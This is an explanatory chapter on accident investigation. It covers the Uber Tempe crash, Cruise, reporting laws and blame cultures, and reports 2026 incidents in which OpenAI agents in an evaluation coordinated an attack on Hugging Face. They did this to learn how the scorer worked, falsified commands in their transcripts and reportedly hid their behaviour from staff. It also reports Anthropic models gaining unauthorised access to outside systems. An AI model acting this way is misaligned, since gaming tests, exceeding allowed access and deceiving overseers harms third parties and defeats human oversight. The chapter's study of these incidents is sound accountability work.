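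The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also lists the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

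The statement about culture is the least secure part of this account, because the NTSB's evidence for a poor culture includes the lack of risk assessment and oversight that the culture is supposed to explain. It would be easier to check the narrower claim that nobody had the job of assessing how removing the second operator would affect a car without Volvo's emergency braking. Investigators could look for a document or meeting in which somebody made that assessment. If they found one, they would have to ask why it made no difference.

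### Ranking the remedies

The hierarchy of controls ranks remedies higher the less they depend on people remembering, noticing or trying hard. US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals grade the results of their own investigations similarly. The table lists the kinds of remedy from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of remedy | Example for Tempe |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Keep the software off public roads until it can predict people crossing anywhere |
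| Reduce the possible harm | Limit test cars to 25 mph |
| Add a safeguard that works by itself | Keep Volvo's emergency braking on, and brake hard even if this only softens the impact |
| Add a device that prompts a person | Sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and inform a supervisor |
| Change staffing and supervision | Put two operators in the car and limit driving to four hours a shift |
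| Write or clarify a rule | Have each operator sign a separate phone policy |
| Train or remind people | Teach operators more about distraction |

Uber had made every change below the first row by the time it resumed public testing in December 2018, or soon afterwards. The lower speed alone was a large improvement, because a car at 25 miles per hour has less than a third of the kinetic energy that it has at 45. Keeping Volvo's braking on posed a real technical problem, which Uber solved in about nine months by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority when both tried to brake.

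The table ranks remedies by how dependable they are, not by how many people they protect. The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them for equipment. It asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety. The table ranks rules and procedures like these low, but they could reach dozens of companies that had not yet had a crash.

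A recommendation also needs an owner and a date. The NTSB (2019) wrote to the four recipients of its recommendations and asked each to reply within 90 days with what it had done or intended to do. Investigators inside a company can go further by specifying how they will know whether the remedy worked. For example, "By 1 June, the head of operations will have somebody review a random hour of video from every operator each month and report the share of time spent looking away" is much easier to check than "Improve the monitoring of operators."

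### What a weak report looks like

A report on the Tempe crash could have been entirely accurate and still weak. It might have read: "The operator was watching a programme on her phone. She had completed her training and knew that this was forbidden. The company has dismissed her and reminded all operators of the policy." If Uber had done nothing more, Volvo's automatic braking would have stayed off, the software would still not have accounted for jaywalkers, and Uber's other operators would have gone on working alone.

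That version's clearest fault is that it stops at operator error. Its only remedy besides dismissal is a reminder, which is the weakest kind. It mentions no managers, although managers chose the staffing, owned the cameras and decided how often to check the video. Reviewers can check a report for all three faults in a few minutes by listing the people in it and the recommendations addressed to each. If every recommendation is for the person at the controls, the investigators probably stopped too soon.

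The wording can also show that a report is weak. "She failed to notice the pedestrian" describes something that did not happen, and relies on knowing afterwards that a pedestrian was there. A better report would describe what she and the car did: "She was looking at her phone, and the car gave no alert." A report should also include explanations that the investigators considered and rejected, as the NTSB did with fatigue and mechanical faults, so that readers can tell whether anybody looked for alternatives.

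The NTSB's report is strong by these standards, but the wording of its probable cause is weaker. The operator comes first and the company's failings follow as contributing factors, so anyone who reads only the first sentence will learn about the phone but not the brakes.

### Learning from what goes right

Erik Hollnagel, who criticised error probabilities, also objects to studying only failures. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he distinguishes Safety-I, the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, from Safety-II, the aim of having as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that investigates only the failure ignores 9,999 chances to learn how people make the task succeed.

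The Tempe crash shows why this could be valuable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Somebody who studied a few dozen of those encounters before the crash might have found that they ended well because an operator was watching. That would have been a strong reason to keep the second operator.

In a 2020 paper, Leveson argues that safety engineering was never what Hollnagel calls Safety-I, because engineers have long designed systems to work safely instead of only reacting to accidents. In a 2022 critique, the psychologist Dominic Cooper found little evidence that Safety-II improves safety in practice. Supporters can reply that Safety-II is fairly new and that accidents are too rare to provide quick proof, but that rarity also makes it hard to prove that the methods they want to supplement work.

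A more practical problem is deciding which work has gone right. By Uber's measures, the operator's 73 earlier trips were successes, and the company had rewarded her for her performance. If she had also been watching programmes on those trips, counting the trips as successes would have concealed the danger. Studying normal work is therefore useful only if somebody looks at how people do it as well as the outcome. At Uber, somebody would have had to watch the video from a few ordinary nights.

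## Who investigates, and how blame affects what is learned

An investigation needs complete records and honest witnesses, and whether it gets them depends on who runs it and what people stand to lose by talking. No investigative body with the NTSB's power to demand records covers AI laboratories, so after the incidents of 2026 the laboratories investigated themselves and decided which outsiders to invite.

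### Three ways to run an investigation

| | The company itself | Invited outsiders | A public body with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, if managers want to look | What the company agrees to share | Whatever it can compel, if it knows what to ask for |
| Independence | Low | Partial, since they need the company's goodwill for the next inquiry | Usually high, though it may depend on the company for technical help |
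| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Often a year or two |
| Publication | The company's choice | Agreed beforehand, usually with redactions | A full report if the aim is to learn, much less if it is building a case |

About six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report disclosed that two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff had advised against stopping an evaluation. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but readers cannot tell what the company left out.

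Fortune (2026) also carried the argument that the public knows about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is more convincing for Anthropic, because the organisations it notified in July had noticed nothing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had detected its intruder and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The police might therefore have eventually traced the attack to OpenAI even if it had disclosed nothing.

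Public bodies with legal powers have different aims, and the NTSB's is to find causes. It can't fine or prosecute anyone, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. It relies on companies such as Uber for technical help but can exclude one that breaks the rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018. Its Tempe investigation took 20 months.

Attorneys general and consumer regulators look for violations of the law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in and already accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". These offices can obtain documents that no invited researcher would see, but a company that receives a subpoena will let lawyers decide what its staff say.

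### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted the best-documented inquiry by invited outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. None of the questions concerned the decisions of OpenAI's staff, although the on-call advice of 27 June fell within the dates. The inquiry also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, and how the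 behaviour had arisen in training.

The inquiry still changed the account of the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI first explained that its models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

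That correction affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would have achieved little. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the required way, so removing them would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

The original plan allowed only two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back, and they ended up with about 1,300. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The extra time also let them correct misunderstandings. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually that of a leading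 coordinator.

No team could have read the transcripts in six days. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one million tokens, and more than 30 working years for 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand.

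The investigators read the transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. The agents had also falsified small parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

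A future inquiry could reduce the first problem by having a model from another company read a sample of the same transcripts. It could also add known events to the transcripts and count how many the AI reader reports, just as a manager can test human supervisors by planting errors.

### The critics and the reply

Critics objected that three investigators and six days were too few for an incident of this size, and that OpenAI had chosen the most convenient part of it to examine. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. The most serious objection is that OpenAI could choose not to invite the same investigators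 again if it disliked what they wrote.

Wijk and colleagues reply to part of this in a footnote. METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage others from inviting outsiders after an incident. They admit that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

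The reply candidly concedes the critics' main point about dependence. The findings about the agents still look sound, because the investigators tested how complete their data was and described its defects. The larger weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI has examined why its staff let the evaluations continue and then restarted them.

Publication also lets readers correct later accounts. In every case of transcript tampering that the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, but Common Dreams later reported that the agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour from the company's human workers.

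### The access METR wants, and what it got at Anthropic

The Hugging Face break-in led METR to propose what a full investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents with AI classifiers;
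- ideally, have parts of the training data removed to see whether the behaviour changes.

METR expects this to take weeks or months, with a quicker and narrower inquiry first. The work at OpenAI was closer to the narrower inquiry, because it included conversations with nine researchers but no study of how training had produced the behaviour.

Anthropic offered more after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It agreed to an inquiry by METR that would last eight weeks, though both sides could extend it, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The inquiry was useful before it had properly begun, because Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth incident in August while compiling material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude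 Cyber Incident*. As of early December 2026, METR appears not to have published its own findings on the incidents.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR still cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The legal exclusion could matter a great deal in an incident, because a company's lawyers often direct its most sensitive internal inquiries.

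Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Those are fair reasons to keep training methods secret, but they would be poor reasons to withhold who received an alarm and what they did next, so an agreement on incidents should allow fewer redactions.

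SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal backing. Replacing METR with a large firm would not necessarily help. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

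### Records for investigating an AI agent

Investigators need to know which records to request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) adapts the human-factors approach from accident investigation to AI agents and divides possible causes into three groups. The examples below apply this scheme to the Hugging Face break-in.

| Type of cause | Meaning | Possible example | Records that would test it |
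|---|---|---|---|
| System | How developers trained and built the agent | OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases | Training documentation, and the ability to run the model |
| Contextual | The task, tools and information that the agent met | Impossible tasks, and a shared software service that let agents see each other's activity | Prompts, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
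| Cognitive | Mistakes in how the agent interpreted its situation or chose an action | The false belief that the scorer would read transcripts | Time-stamped logs of actions and written reasoning |

Public reports of incidents rarely include such material, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep it and give it to investigators on request. The inquiry at OpenAI shows why they need to start keeping it before an incident. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to work out approximate times. Given the falsified commands, it also seems wise to store a second copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

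The scheme helps investigators avoid concluding too quickly that "the model misbehaved". Its cognitive category needs care, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, just as a person's explanation may be wrong. The scheme also concentrates on the agent, so somebody investigating why OpenAI resumed its evaluations would still need a method such as CAST that covers managers. Nobody seems to have tested whether two analysts would classify the same incident in the same way, and inconsistent classification was a weakness of HFACS.

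### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Staff who expect punishment have a reason to say little and keep poor records. A *just culture* is a policy of treating honest error as information while still holding people responsible for recklessness. A common version, from the safety consultant David Marx, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Suppose three remote workers at the invented robotaxi company each send a car past a school bus. The first misreads a blurred image, and the company should support the worker and improve the image. The second skips the final check, as everyone on the desk does to meet the handling-time target, and the company should coach the worker and change the target. The third knows the danger but answers without opening the image, and may deserve dismissal.

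The second case is the hardest, because managers who created the pressure can call the worker reckless. Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where an organisation draws it. A supervisor who set the target should not decide whether the worker was reckless.

Danish air traffic control provides some evidence that protecting people makes them more willing to report errors. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory for controllers while guaranteeing confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most errors. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Compulsion alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because controllers could easily have kept quiet about events nobody else had seen. But the law changed several things at once, so protection may not explain the whole increase either. More reports also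 do not prove that flying became safer.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She argues that in both cases automation had changed how much control people had, but the public's idea of who was responsible had not changed to match.

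The Tempe case only partly fits this idea. In March 2019 the prosecutor who reviewed the crash found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Eight months later, the NTSB published its findings on the company's failings. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

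She was partly to blame, because she had broken a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But the blame was unfairly distributed. Prosecutors charged her and none of the managers who had removed her colleague and rarely checked the videos. This is partly because it is much easier to prove what one person did with a phone than to prove that a series of management decisions was a crime.

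Such a prosecution can also make the next investigation harder. The operator spoke to the NTSB, but after her case a lawyer would probably advise anyone in her position to say nothing. This is a reason to collect evidence that doesn't depend on testimony, such as logs and video, and to examine the managers before deciding whom to charge, but not to give every operator immunity.

### Whether blameless reviews let managers off

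Many software companies hold *blameless* reviews after a failure. Google's engineers popularised the practice, in which reviewers assume that everyone meant well and did their best with the information they had. People speak more freely as a result, and the reviewers can concentrate on what to change.

Critics reply that if nobody is to blame, nobody has to answer for a bad decision. In a 2009 article, the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals had taken the no-blame approach too far. They wrote that doctors who habitually failed to clean their hands should face penalties if their hospital had made it easy to do so. The argument is stronger for managers, who usually have more time to decide than operators do and more power to change the conditions.

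A review can examine managers' decisions without looking for someone to blame. It should record each important decision, the role of the person who made it, what they knew and which alternatives they rejected. If an engineer missed an alert at three in the morning after an executive cut the night shift, the review can keep the engineer anonymous but should require the executive to explain the cut. A separate group should handle discipline, so that people do not have to treat every question in the review as an accusation. Reviewers can also count how often their reports identify a decision made above the level of supervisor. If they never do, the review process is probably shielding mainly managers from blame.

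### Cruise's second failure

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's handling of the crash harmed the company more than the crash itself did. When its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles and NHTSA the next day, they played a video but did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew. Poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly in the video. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories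 that blamed the Cruise car for the original impact.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned in November, the company dismissed nine other executives in December, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

Much of this is known because Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and then published its report. The lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Invited outsiders can therefore investigate managers' decisions if the client allows it. OpenAI did not ask METR and Redwood to investigate its managers' decisions.

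The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But federal prosecutors, unlike the law firm, could threaten a criminal case. In an agreement with them in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine.

An organisation can guard against a similar failure by assigning one person to check what it tells outsiders against what its staff know. That person should state the worst known fact first, in words, instead of leaving regulators to find it in a video.

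### Duties to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, but they may not alter the system, even to repair it, in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until they have told the authorities.

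Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The first major amendment to the Act, which came into force at about that time (Faegre Drinker, 2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until then. Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

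California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential. KQED explains that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law because it injured no one, caused no catastrophe and happened during a safety evaluation.

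The exclusion for evaluations may be narrower than that. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exemption did not apply. The company could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. The law leaves this question open after the most serious incident so far, so it needs clearer wording. The simplest change would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt.

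In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent forms to government websites, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and fix the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. It is unclear whether a company that ignored this would face a penalty.

### Lawsuits and candour

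California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

These cases could make companies less open. OpenAI's statement that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response is useful both to people trying to learn from the incident and to a lawyer arguing that the company was negligent. California's rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but they don't similarly protect a frank published explanation. A cautious company might publish the repair without the reasons. It might also run its next inquiry through its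 lawyers, which would put the results in the privileged category that METR cannot see.

Legal pressure can also lead to more disclosure. Subpoenas may uncover facts that a voluntary report omitted, and Cruise's experience shows that concealment can harm a company far more than disclosure. Anthropic still published its October report on unintended actions while the FTC's inquiry was under way. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger. A law could protect candour by barring the use of incident reports in suits for damages, as is done with NTSB reports, while leaving the underlying logs and messages available to both sides.

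### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards, and publishes warnings. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days and has not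 broken the rules in the previous five years. The programme does not protect people who report crimes or accidents.

The system has received more than two million reports. They can reveal a confusing chart or a badly designed switch, but not how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report. The waiver may also encourage some pilots to file mainly to protect themselves, though their reports can still contain useful warnings.

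AI companies also need to hear about each other's near misses. Anthropic found its own incidents in July only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A confidential system could spread such warnings before a company was ready to comment publicly.

Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI laboratories, and readers would immediately recognise the source of a report about hundreds of agents sharing a message board. The reporting system might work better at first for the larger groups who supervise AI in daily use, such as remote workers at robotaxi companies, doctors and programmers. For the laboratories, the body running the system could combine several reports into one warning about a type of failure, and accept reports from contractors and outside testers, so that a company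 could not easily work out who had made a report.
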